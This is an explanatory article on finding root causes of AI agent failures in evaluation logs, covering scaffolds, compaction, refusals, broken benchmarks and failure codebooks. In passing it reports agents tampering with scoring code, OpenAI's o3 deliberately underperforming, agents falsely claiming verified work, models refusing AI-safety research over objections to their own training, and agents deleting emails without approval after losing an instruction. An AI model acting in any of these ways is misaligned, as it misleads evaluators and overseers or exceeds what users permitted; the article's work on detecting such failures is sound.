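# Why AI Agents Fail Evaluations: Finding Root Causes in Run Logs

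## What a failed run records, and what an explanation of it must say

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with little human help. Developers and independent evaluators test agents by giving them tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a fact on the web, and counting the successes. A failed task counts as zero, so the score does not show why the agent failed. The reasons, when they can be recovered, are in the log, which is the full record of what the agent received, did and submitted. Failure analysis means reading these logs to find out why attempts failed. Developers use it to improve their agents, and anyone judging a low score needs it to tell whether the agent lacked an ability or there was a problem with the test.

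### How an agent works on a task

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, a developer wraps it in software that sends it a description of the goal and the available tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and then reads its reply. If the reply requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. Each such round is a step. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or a limit stops it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that these loops range from a handful of model calls to thousands of steps.

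A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the final grade. The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies the tools and prompts, applies the stopping rules, and controls how much of the conversation the model sees at each turn. The harness is a second layer of software that launches the agent, keeps the record, and passes the result to a grader. The grader may be an exact comparison with a stored answer, a suite of software tests, or another language model with a marking scheme.

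Terms vary. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the scaffold an "agent harness", the harness an "evaluation harness" and a run a "trial". Others call the log a transcript, a trace or a trajectory. Anthropic points out that a test of "an agent" tests the model and its scaffold working together. A failure may therefore come from either.

### What the log holds

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs, and ask of each item which part of the system produced it. Laid out that way, a log looks roughly like this:

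| Stage | What the log holds | What produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task instructions, starting files, set-up script | Task |
| Inputs | Tool descriptions, extra prompts, stopping rules | Scaffold |
| Inputs | Standing instructions to the model | Model provider |
| Execution | Reasoning, messages, requests to use tools | Model |
| Execution | Tool results, error messages | Environment |
| Execution | Cuts to the conversation history | Scaffold |
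| Outputs | Submitted answer | Model |
| Outputs | The limit that stopped the run, if one did | Scaffold or harness |
| Outputs | Correct answer or marking scheme | Task |
| Outputs | Grade and the reasons for it | Grader |

The model's inputs are hard to reconstruct because its instructions come from the task, the scaffold and the provider, and these can conflict even when each instruction is reasonable on its own. The grading record matters just as much, because without the marking scheme and the grader's reasons, a reader can see that the answer failed but not whether the grader was right to fail it.

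Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, produces detailed logs. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. For each run, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log contains the input, the target answer, the files and set-up script, the conversation, the scores, and any error or limit that halted the run. It also records individual events, which UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* describes. For each model call, it records the exact list of messages the model received. For each tool call, it records the arguments, the result, any error, and how much of the result the software cut off. This record can still omit the cause of a failure, because Inspect keeps only about the first 100 lines of what a command prints in the test environment.

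A log can hold more than the model received in a given call. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. As a run nears that limit, the scaffold shortens the history, a process called compaction. UK AISI's *Compaction* explains that in Inspect this changes only what the model receives, while the agent keeps the full history. Someone who reads the conversation from the top will therefore find an instruction at the start and may conclude that the model ignored it. Only the message list attached to the later model calls shows whether the model was still receiving that instruction.

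### A run of 20 steps

In an invented run, the agent has a data archive containing a table of 400 records. The opening message tells it to report the average of one column, leaving out any record whose status is "withdrawn". Forty records are withdrawn, and the correct average over the remaining 360 is 50.0. The average over all 400 is 51.0.

At steps 1 and 2 the agent lists the files and finds the archive. At steps 3 to 6 it sends the same malformed unpacking command four times and gets the same error message each time. At step 7 it fixes the command and the archive opens. At steps 8 to 10 it prints large parts of the table, which fills the context window. Just before the model's turn at step 11, the scaffold deletes the oldest messages and leaves a one-line statement of the goal, "report the average of the column". The model can no longer see the rule about withdrawn records. At steps 12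 and 13 the agent loads the table and looks for missing values. At step 14 it averages all 400 records and gets 51.0. At steps 15 to 17 it saves the figure and writes a short script that recomputes the average as a check. At step 18 the script crashes because the agent misspelled a file name. At step 19 the agent reports the answer as checked. At step 20 it submits 51.0, and the grader marks it wrong.

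Scaffolds do lose rules in the way step 11 describes. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from a copy they could execute but not read, under three rules against cheating. Whenever the history grew too long, the scaffold had the model summarise its work and replaced the history with the summary. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. The goal survived, and the agent's progress was saved in files it could read again, but the rules were recorded only in the history that the summaries replaced.

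(The invented case is harsher in one respect. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, Salle and colleagues found that earlier and more frequent compaction barely moved the scores. The rules that disappeared governed how the agent should work, and a program can pass its tests without them. In the archive task the lost rule determines the answer.)

### Four questions inside "why did it fail?"

Someone who asks why this run failed may want to know what went wrong, at which step, which component was responsible, or whether correcting the error would have changed the outcome. A failure mode is a named, observable way of going wrong, such as repeating the same step, and this run has five candidates.

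| Step | What went wrong | Component responsible | Would correcting it have changed the grade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | Repeats a malformed command | Model | No, step 7 repaired it |
| 11 | Exclusion rule lost from view | Scaffold | Probably |
| 14 | Averages all 400 records | Model, on the instructions the scaffold had left it | Yes |
| 18 | Check script crashes | Model | No, it would have recomputed 51.0 |
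| 19 | Reports a check that never succeeded | Model | No |

Almost any one-line explanation of the run answers one of the four questions and gets another wrong. "It got the average wrong at step 14" identifies the right step but wrongly suggests that the model cannot average a column properly, when it did exactly what its remaining instructions asked. "It reported success falsely" describes a real failure mode, arguably the most worrying thing in the log, but an honest report at step 19 would have earned the same grade. "It kept repeating a broken command" describes the largest block of visible errors, but that trouble was over by step 8.

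Research on failure analysis has also tended to separate these questions, though rarely all four at once. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked which agent in a cooperating team was responsible for a failure, and at which step. They started from the observation that a run can contain many mistakes, not all of which cause it to fail. The method in *DeFA* (2026) first looks for the step where a correct alternative was feasible and would have turned failure into success, then classifies the error at that step. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, reserves "error" for a problematic step and "failure" for the final outcome. This distinction is useful because the run above contains several errors and one failure.

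The question of which component failed needs more care than it usually gets. The sample log in UK AISI's *Log Viewer* includes a run that scored as incorrect because the model had trouble forming a correct function call. The fault could lie with the model, but it could equally lie with the scaffold if the description of the tool was unclear, and the error message alone can't settle which. Step 11 is also ambiguous. Here a fixed rule in the scaffold did the trimming, so the scaffold is the likely cause. But many scaffolds have the model write the summary, as in the experiment by Salle and colleagues, and in that case the model has dropped its own instruction. One could also argue that the model shares the blame at step 11, because a careful worker would have questioned a status column full of "withdrawn". *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026)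 advises settling questions about the environment before questions about the AI system, because a missing tool or an unclear instruction can distort any measurement of ability. The task and the grader can also cause failures, though both were sound in the archive run.

### Symptoms and root causes

A symptom is what a reader notices, while a root cause is the condition whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The two can be far apart in a log because agents usually continue after they go wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an ordinary program tends to halt with an error message at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong result.

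Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, sort the errors in between by tracing how information passes from step to step. They mark where a deviation enters, where later steps carry it forward, where the agent corrects it, and where it finally shows, which they call the "final failure symptom". In the archive run, the malformed command is a deviation that the agent corrected. The loss of the rule is a deviation that enters at step 11, step 14 carries it into the arithmetic, and the symptom is the 51.0 at step 20. Steps 18 and 19 are new errors that did not contribute to the wrong number.

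Two rows of the table still pass the test for a root cause, since correcting either step 11 or step 14 would make the run succeed. The trimming is the better candidate because it explains the wrong average, and not the reverse. (Research on locating failures has a formal notion for this purpose, the decisive error, but it sometimes gives an unexpected answer when the fault lies outside the agent's own actions.) Some failed runs have no single decisive error, so an analyst who insists on a root cause for every failure will end up inventing some. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) puts such runs in a separate group, and puts runs that succeed despite a decisive error in another.

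The step 11 row includes "probably" because the log shows that the rule was missing when the agent computed the average, but not what the agent would have done with the rule in front of it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measures how much a missing instruction matters. An agent had to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, without deleting any until the user approved. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. But the summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions altogether, and in 47 of them the agent deleted nothing without approval during the experiment. Even when the researchers restated the instruction straight after compaction, 13 sessions in 100 ended in unauthorised deletions.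 Losing the instruction made a violation much more likely, but did not by itself determine the outcome. For a single run, then, an explanation can only give the probability that correcting the suspected cause would have changed the outcome, and estimating that probability properly means changing the cause and running the task again more than once.

### When a failure stands as evidence

People sometimes cite failed runs to show that a model cannot do something, and this claim matters most when the ability would be dangerous. Kirgis and colleagues describe a case in which researchers at UK AISI found that they had been underestimating what models could do in a cybersecurity evaluation. In some runs the model had refused the task, and in others it had stopped engaging, but the grader scored both as failures. From the scores alone, the researchers might have concluded that the models lacked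 the technical skill for cyberattacks.

It would be the same mistake to treat the archive run as proof that the model cannot follow an exclusion rule, because the model did not have the rule when it needed it. Now suppose that in a second run the scaffold trims nothing, so the rule stays in view throughout, and the agent still averages all 400 records. It submits 51.0 and the grader marks it wrong. This failure does count, at least a little, against the model's ability to follow the rule. The two runs have the same answer and the same grade, and can be told apart only by the message list at step 14.

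## Checking that the failure was the agent's and not the test's

A failed run counts against an agent only if the test was passable and the model tried to pass it. Evaluators can check both conditions across a whole batch of runs before explaining any single failure. They can do much of this without reading the logs closely, because broken tests and refusals tend to show up in simple counts.

### The order of the checks

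The first step is to check that the logs are complete. Dubois and colleagues discard empty and incomplete runs, then confirm that every pairing of a model with a test has the same number of runs. A shortfall can mean that some runs crashed, and the cause is worth finding before deleting them. An agent that launches heavy computations may crash its test environment more often than one that gives up early, so dropping the crashed runs would make the first agent look better than it is.

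Some faults leave a log that looks complete. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes several from 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a common way of scoring them). When an agent hit a model provider's request limit and the scaffold neither retried nor reported the error, the harness recorded a wrong answer. One provider also replaced a model but kept its name, so runs before and after the switch tested different models.

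The next step is to count, for each model, the messages in its logs and their types, how often its turns include a tool call, and how many runs ended at a limit. A success after only a message or two suggests a lucky guess or a broken grader, while a very long failure may mean the agent was stuck in a loop. If the logs contain few tool results, the tools may have been set up wrongly. If they contain many automatic reminders to continue, the model is not working the way the scaffold expects. If many runs stop at a limit, the budget may have determined the score. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising with the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), up to 50 million.

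The analyst then looks for tasks that almost no model solves. Such a task may just be hard, but there is more reason to suspect the test if stronger models fail it more often than weaker ones, because an agent that follows the rules correctly will fail a task whose answer key violates those rules.

The analyst reads logs last, using the counts to choose which ones. Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling passes as well as failures, short logs as well as long ones, runs that ended near a limit, tasks on which repeated attempts had different results, and easy tasks that a model failed although it had solved harder ones. Reading only the start and end of some logs leaves time to cover more of them. Reading also shows the analyst what else to count, so in practice the two steps repeat.

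### Nine models and 6,390 logs

The cybersecurity case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, in which refusals looked like a lack of skill, comes from *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025), by Jerome Wynne and Cozmin Ududec of UK AISI. Wynne and Ududec tested nine models from two developers (A1 to A4 and B1 to B5) on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking exercises where the agent succeeds by finding a hidden string, the flag. They ran each model ten times on each task, producing 6,390 logs.

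The agent had a command line, a Python tool, two reverse-engineering tools and a tool for submitting a flag. It could submit any number of times. A run ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. If the model replied without calling a tool, the scaffold inserted a message telling it to continue, so a model that had stopped trying could keep producing messages until it reached the context or token limit.

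The scores alone looked good. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. Log length was the first numerical sign of a problem. Most logs had between 100 and 800 messages, and those under 100 tended to be successes. But about 30% of B4's logs had roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this refusal into the submission tool, which only checked whether a string was the flag. It called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

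How much refusals like these lower a score depends on how they are spread across tasks. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries, it will solve the task at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. If it refuses three attempts in ten at random, that falls only to 78%, but if it refuses all ten, it falls to zero. B4's refusals seem to have clustered on particular tasks. In a closer look at ten tasks that no model solved, B4 hardly used the command line or Python on seven.

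Tool-call rates revealed a different problem. The scaffold expected a tool call in every turn, but B1, B2 and B3 each called a tool in fewer than 75% of turns and used part of their budgets on reminders to continue. B4 passed this check because its refusals were tool calls. A high rate is therefore good evidence that the tools work, but only weak evidence that the model is working on the task.

### Refusing and giving up

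A hard refusal is an outright statement that the model will not do the task. A text search found one stock refusal phrase in 30% of B4's logs and 10% of B5's, and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31% of B5's. (The institute's shorter summary, UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, gives the 10% and roughly 30% figures as if they belonged to two different agents, and leaves out B4's refusals.)

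Text searches probably undercount refusals. Dubois and colleagues ran 40 hacking tasks ten times each, got a surprisingly low score, and found logs in which the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught only a few of these runs, because models refuse in many different words. The team then switched to a scanner, an automatic check run over logs, which used a language model to sort each run into one of four grades. In a run with no refusal, the agent tries in earnest. In a partial refusal, it objects but still makes meaningful progress. In an indirect refusal, it avoids the task without saying so. In a critical refusal, it refuses persistently and never attempts the task.

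Refusals also occur outside hacking tasks and in models released after early 2025. UK AISI found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused research tasks related to AI safety, sometimes because they objected to taking part in their own training.

Gradual disengagement is harder to classify. In the 6,390 logs, A1, B2 and B3 often made a first attempt and then declared the task impossible, asked the user for help, or summarised their progress without calling any more tools. Their typical message was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. The messages grew longer during a run, and long messages tended to come without tool calls. Wynne and Ududec had a language model check ten failed logs from each model. It found that B1, B2 and B3 told the user that the task was unsolvable, asked for more information, or gave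 the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages.

UK AISI calls this a soft refusal, but a model may also stop because it has run out of ideas, which is an ordinary failure, or because it has correctly concluded that the task is impossible. In one resignation message, A1 blamed "our lack of access to the critical program files". If those files were missing, the test was at fault, but confirming that would require inspecting the test environment.

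Wynne and Ududec acknowledge the limits of their study. They had no fixed protocol for reading logs. Their language-model checks covered only a subset of runs, looked at one message at a time, and left out tool calls and the models' private reasoning. They spot-checked the results but did not measure the error rate. They did not re-run the tasks with the refusals removed, so they could not determine how many more tasks B4 would have solved. The study still shows that B4's score is no basis for saying what B4 could not do.

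### When the answer key is wrong

Refusals are one of the ways a score can misstate an agent's ability. Kirgis and colleagues catalogued these problems after reading hundreds of logs and comparing their findings with reports from evaluation organisations.

| Effect on the score | Threat | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Looking up the answer | Web agents found the test's answers in a public dataset |
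| Too high | Shortcuts | Coding agents read the later, repaired version of a program in its change history |
| Too high | Tampering | Agents edited the scoring code so that it reported success |
| Too low | Deliberate underperformance | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong |
| Too low | Barriers in the environment | Installing missing software packages raised a cybersecurity score by 10% |
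| Too low | Grading faults | Overly strict numerical margins understated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% on one benchmark |
| Too low | Refusals | The grader scored both hard and soft refusals as failures |

Only the problems in the lower four rows can turn a capable agent's run into a failure. Those in the upper rows still matter when comparing agents, because an honest agent looks worse beside one that found the answers online.

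Their case study is the airline part of τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent talks with a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must obey a written policy. Kirgis and colleagues took results from 13 models and began with the warning signs described above: tasks that succeeded less than 5% of the time, and tasks that the more capable models failed relatively often. They then gave two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the logs, the policy and the answer key, with a five-step procedure:

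1. Confirm that the grader marked the run as a failure.
2. Check whether the agent obeyed the written policy.
3. Check whether it reasonably did what the customer asked.
4. Look for a flaw in the test, such as an answer key that contradicts the policy or the database, or a request with several fair readings of which the key accepts one.
5. Blame the test only if the agent passed steps 2 and 3 and such a flaw best explains the failure.

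The researchers then checked every task by hand and found 25 of the 50 faulty. In nine, the expected actions broke the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling a booking that did not qualify for cancellation. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had database or grading errors, including an upgrade tool that changed the ticket price but not the cabin.

They measured each agent by its estimated chance of solving a task five times out of five. Averaged over the models, this was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. If each task carries equal weight, agents averaged only about 1.6% on the discarded half. Removing any 25 tasks that nearly every agent fails would have roughly doubled the score, whether those tasks were broken or just hard, so the case that the benchmark was flawed rests on the readings rather than on this rise.

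Those readings hold up fairly well against a separate manual audit by Amazon AGI, which Kirgis and colleagues discovered only after finishing their own. That audit flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which they had also flagged. The language models flagged too many sound tasks. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged nine. An analyst who trusted GPT-5 alone would have blamed the tests for many failures that were the agent's own.

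One of three objections that Kirgis and colleagues answer is that better benchmarks would make this work unnecessary. They accept this in principle but reply that designers can't foresee everything an agent will do on a long task. The airline benchmark supports them, since people used it widely before anyone noticed that half its tasks were faulty. Another objection is that only outcomes matter, so a win by an unexpected route still counts. They reply that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a win that depends on a quirk of the test predicts little.

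The remaining objection is that reading logs with language models is expensive, and that someone must now evaluate the reader as well as the agent. They answer that finding one described behaviour in a log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and that a reader model goes through each log only a few times. That seems right about cost, but the 12 sound tasks that GPT-5 flagged suggest that reliability is still of some concern and that people need to check what such a reader flags.

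### Faults that also appear in successful runs

The share of failed runs that contain a fault isn't enough to show that the fault caused the failures, because it may be just as common in successful runs. Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 1,634 logs from AssistantBench (web research tasks), CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of scientific papers) and SciCode (scientific programming problems). For each fault, they computed how often it appeared in failed runs and in successful ones.

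| Benchmark | Instruction violated (failed / successful) | Barrier in the environment (failed / successful) | Tool-use failure (failed / successful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 67% / 45% | 56% / 2% | 32% / 25% |
| CORE-Bench | 63% / 28% | 40% / 11% | 90% / 84% |
| SciCode | 11% / 0% | 44% / 28% | 98% / 100% |

On AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, more than 60% of failed runs violated an explicit instruction, but so did 45% and 28% of successful runs, respectively. Many violations therefore did not make the run fail. On SciCode, every successful run had at least one tool-use failure, so these failures are nearly useless for explaining why a run failed.

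The percentages depend on how each failure was defined. On AssistantBench, a run counted as hitting a barrier if it ended without a final answer and neither the step limit nor a repeated navigation error explained why. Such a run could hardly succeed, so the definition largely accounts for the gap between 56% and 2%. On CORE-Bench, "instruction violated" meant that the agent's results file had the wrong labels or the wrong type of data, which can happen even when the agent reproduces a paper correctly. Kapoor and colleagues hand-checked 49 of the flagged instruction violations on AssistantBench and confirmed 87%, but they did not check that category on CORE-Bench, and they did not measure how many violations GPT-5 missed.

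An agent given conflicting instructions can also appear disobedient. AssistantBench tells agents to return an empty answer if they can't find the information, but the scaffold told them to return text and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some models followed the scaffold's instructions and explained why they were abstaining, and the grader counted the explanations as wrong answers. Logs can also reveal undeserved successes. One scaffold for τ-Bench included worked examples taken from the test itself, and Kapoor and colleagues discarded all its results after spending about $1,000 on them.

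### Finding faulty tests automatically

Reading logs is slow, so several groups have asked whether language models can find the faults. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners for four flaws and compared their output with human readings of 742 logs. Two of the flaws, access to the correct answer and answers that are easy to guess, can make an agent look better than it is. The other two, broken tools and instructions that leave the required answer format unclear, can make a good run fail.

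Human readers and scanners graded each log from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no evidence of the flaw, and a 1 meant ambiguous evidence. A 2 meant a clear flaw that did not affect the validity of the result, such as a broken tool that the agent worked around. A 3 meant a clear flaw that affected whether the agent passed. Grades of 2 and above counted as flags. The table gives the share of real flaws that each scanner flagged and, after the semicolon, the share of its flags that the readers confirmed.

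| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 70%; 39% | 42%; 62% |
| Easy to guess | 93%; 62% | 44%; 69% |
| Unclear answer format | 25%; 37% | 45%; 31% |
| Tool failure | 74%; 16% | 17%; 12% |

The scanners were weakest on the two flaws that matter most for explaining failures. When GPT-5.4 blamed a tool, the readers agreed about one time in six. These figures are rough because the readers confirmed only ten tool failures and could see the scanners' output, which may have biased their grades towards it. Missing context was part of the problem. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves software for the agent to install, and GPT-5.4 often reported the resulting errors as faults in the test. Counting error messages can't show whether a missing package is a defect or part of the task.

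The scanners still helped readers find real faults in the tests. Some CORE-Bench tasks did not specify how many digits to report, so some correct numbers failed. CORE-Bench also rejected "light blue" where the answer key had "blue". On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, some reasonable fixes failed because hidden tests checked for details missing from the task description.

Finding no flaws is also limited evidence. If 5% of runs contain a flaw and a scanner catches a share *s* of them, the chance that it flags none of *n* logs is (1 − 0.05*s*)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% at about 120 logs for a scanner that catches half of the flawed runs, and at about 75 for a person who catches 80%. If that scanner flags none of 120 logs, it is therefore unlikely that 5% or more of runs are flawed, but a particular task could still be broken. The calculation also assumes that the logs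 are independent, which ten attempts at the same task are not.

Other teams use language models to inspect the tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks it audited. Removing those tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and changed the ranking of models. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) checks a task's instructions, data and grading script against one another. It found 12 problems in a scientific benchmark that its creators confirmed, and an audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks cost under $15. Mohl and colleagues report that adding run logs to such audits turned up more problems in some cases. Logs alone are not enough, because a fault in the scoring code may leave no trace in them.

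### Sorting the failed runs

Every failed run should go into one of three groups before anyone assigns it a cause.

Before judging the agent, the analyst asks whether a competent agent, given the same instructions, tools and budget, could have produced an answer that the grader would accept. If the answer key was wrong, a required tool was broken or the provider cut off the connection, the failure counts as a test fault, whatever else the agent did. Checking this first keeps the analyst from blaming a model that gave up because the task was impossible. A missing tool counts as a test fault only if the designers meant to supply it.

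If the test was sound, the analyst should next check whether the model tried. A run counts as a refusal if the model refused throughout, avoided the task or was stopped by a provider's safety block. It counts as a genuine attempt if the model objected but then made meaningful progress, or if it worked on the task and then gave up. If the model gave up, the analyst should record the step where it stopped, since stopping early may be the cause of the failure.

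Every other failed run is a genuine attempt, including the archive run, where the task and the grader were sound but the scaffold lost the rule. A genuine attempt may still fail because of something outside the model.

Evaluators should exclude test faults from the calculation for every model alike. Refusals need more care, because a model might have either failed or solved the tasks it refused. Suppose that, of 100 runs, ten are test faults, 30 are refusals and 60 are genuine attempts, of which 20 succeed. The raw score is 20%, and the success rate among genuine attempts is 33%. The success rate on the 90 sound tests would be 22% if the model would have failed every task it refused, and 56% if it would have solved them all. Someone using these runs to argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability should report the whole range from 22% to 56%, and can narrow it only by getting the model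 to attempt the tasks it refused.

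## Defining the causes so that different readers can apply them

After setting aside test faults and refusals, the analyst must assign a cause to each remaining failed run, all of which are genuine attempts. One reader of the archive run could easily write "ignored the instructions" and another "lost the instructions", so a tally of such notes would depend on who read the logs. Analysts therefore need a codebook, a written list of failure modes with definitions, examples and rules for breaking ties. It must be precise enough that a second reader can use it without consulting the first.

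### Building the codebook

Kirgis and colleagues suggest starting with a very general question, reading some logs, and narrowing the question into a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. For example, "Did the agent forget something?" might become three conditions that a reader can check against the log: the agent received a piece of information, a later action depended on it, and the agent acted as if it had never received it.

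The first logs an analyst reads should be varied, because different causes turn up in different kinds of run. Loops produce long logs, early stops produce short ones, and context loss mostly affects runs long enough for the scaffold to trim the history. The screening sample, which mixes scores, lengths and limit hits, works here too once the analyst adds runs that met tool errors. Dubois and colleagues also advise oversampling rare groups, and note that reading about five turns on either side of a key moment can be more useful than reading a whole log. Oversampling distorts the share of each cause, so the analyst needs a separate random sample to estimate how common each cause is across all runs.

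Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) followed the whole procedure in *AgentRx*, using failed runs from a customer-service test, a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services, and a team of agents that works with web pages and files. Three annotators read each log step by step. Whenever the agent failed to make progress towards a correct outcome, even if it later repaired the error, they recorded the step, a short concrete description and a reason. They compared each new note with the earlier ones, merged related notes into broader categories, and continued until new logs showed no new kinds of failure. Then they froze the definitions, re-labelled the earlier logs, and labelled 45 runs from other datasets to see whether the categories transferred. They ended with nine categories and 170 labelled runs. Social scientists call this approach grounded theory, and it also produced the Berkeley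 taxonomy of failures in teams of agents.

Grouping the notes takes the most judgement. "Left out the folder name" and "forgot a closing quotation mark" belong together because the same fix would help with both. A category is too broad if it mixes errors that need different fixes. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a list that experts made for WebShop, a simulated online shop. The label "inefficient plan" covered agents that switched between result pages and new searches without using what they found, along with other kinds of wasted effort that need different fixes.

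Each category then needs a written definition, with an example that fits and one that nearly fits but doesn't. Barke and colleagues wrote yes-or-no questions for pairs of categories that readers kept confusing. To tell whether an agent departed from a good plan or made a bad one, the reader asks whether the plan itself was correct. *Sanzaru* (2026), a study of three-agent teams in a bomb-defusal game, had its coders (language models) name the closest alternative to each label they chose, which is an easy way to find definitions that overlap.

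Trial labelling shows whether different people apply the definitions the same way. For *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a conversational agent, two coders labelled the same 40 turns, compared results and revised the codebook where they had disagreed. They then labelled a fresh sample independently. Agreement on the first 40 turns would have proved little, because the coders had already discussed them. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), two researchers wrote notes on 200 randomly chosen incidents, their team settled on 12 failure modes, and the same two researchers then coded 139 incidents independently.

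The usual rule is to stop when new logs yield no new category. Lu and colleagues, who used language models to code the logs, stopped once *aₜ*, the number of categories added in round *t*, had stayed below a small threshold for two consecutive rounds. On three benchmarks, the resulting codebooks covered between 74% and 91% of the failure types that human experts had listed. They also included some that the experts had missed, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out.

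This rule can only find causes that appear in the sample, and a sample can miss rare ones. If a cause affects 2% of runs, 60 randomly chosen logs will contain no case of it about 30% of the time. A codebook should therefore keep an "other" category and require a written explanation each time it is used. Without that category, readers put cases that don't fit into whichever category is broadest. Barke and colleagues saw a language-model judge overuse "failure to follow instructions or plan" in this way. When they gave the judge evidence about which specific rules the agent had broken, it moved some of those runs to their actual causes. If several explanations under "other" start to look alike, the analyst can draft a new category from them, but then has to recheck the earlier logs against it.

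A codebook also needs a label for cases that the log does not settle. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, collected 395 disputed claims by agents and left 56 unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work. This label should be separate from "other", because unresolved cases need a better log, while cases marked "other" need a better codebook.

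### Seven causes

The seven entries below cover most failures of a single agent working with tools. Each is a failure mode, and whether it is also the root cause of a particular run's failure is a separate judgement.

| Cause | Test | Signals in the log | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed command | The tool rejects the request, and the tool's documentation alone explains why | Syntax errors, missing arguments, unknown options | Tool misuse |
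| Tool misuse | The request is valid, but it does not do what the agent intended, or the agent misreads the result | Wrong file or tool; a message that misdescribes the output above it | Missing domain knowledge |
| Context loss | The agent received some information, later needed it, and acted as if it had never had it | Trimming or a summary shortly before the error; the agent looks up something it already had | Missing domain knowledge |
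| Looping | The agent repeats an action or a cycle of actions three times or more, with no change in the situation or the result | Identical requests, identical errors | Missing domain knowledge |
| Premature termination | The agent ends the run with the task unfinished, budget left and a useful next step open | Early submission; a list of "next steps" | False claim of completion |
| False claim of completion | The agent reports an action or result that its own log contradicts | "Verified" or "all tests pass" with no matching tool call | Tool misuse |
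| Missing domain knowledge | A fact about the subject, absent from the log, would have let the agent proceed correctly | Valid commands in the service of a wrong method | Tool misuse |

Variants of the archive task show how the tests work. In one, the agent enters the malformed command `unzip data.zip -d` and gets the error "must specify directory". The `-d` option needs a folder name after it, and a reader can see the fault without knowing anything about the task.

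For tool misuse, suppose an agent wants to know how many records are withdrawn and runs `grep -c withdrawn records.csv`, which counts the lines containing that word. The output is 43, so the agent writes "43 records are withdrawn". The true number is 40, because three lines contain the word only in a comments column. The command worked, but the agent misread its output. Barke and colleagues gave misread output its own category, and it was the decisive problem in 20% to 34% of the failed runs in each of their four groups. An invalid request was decisive in one run out of 170. If an analyst's own logs show a similar pattern, it is worth splitting tool misuse into misread output and invalid requests.

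A reader needs two places in the log to establish context loss. For example, the opening message contains "leave out withdrawn records", but at step 14 the agent writes "the task is to average the column" and averages every record.

A loop can include several different commands. For example, an agent is looping if it keeps switching between pages 1 and 2 of search results without changing the query. An agent that checks every minute whether a long computation has finished is not looping, because the computation may have done so since the last check. The threshold of three is arbitrary, but all readers must use the same one.

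In a case of premature termination, the agent stops after nine of its 100 permitted steps without submitting a number. Its final message is "I have unpacked the archive and found the table. The next step would be to compute the average."

An agent making a false claim of completion might write "I computed the average with two separate scripts and the results agree" when, according to the log, one script finished and the other crashed.

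Missing domain knowledge is the hardest cause to see because nothing in the log looks broken. Suppose an agent has to report the average sound level from a table of noise readings. Given readings of 50 and 60 decibels, it answers 55. Every command ran and the arithmetic was right, but the decibel scale is logarithmic, so the correct method averages the sound energy and gives about 57.4.

### Where the definitions meet

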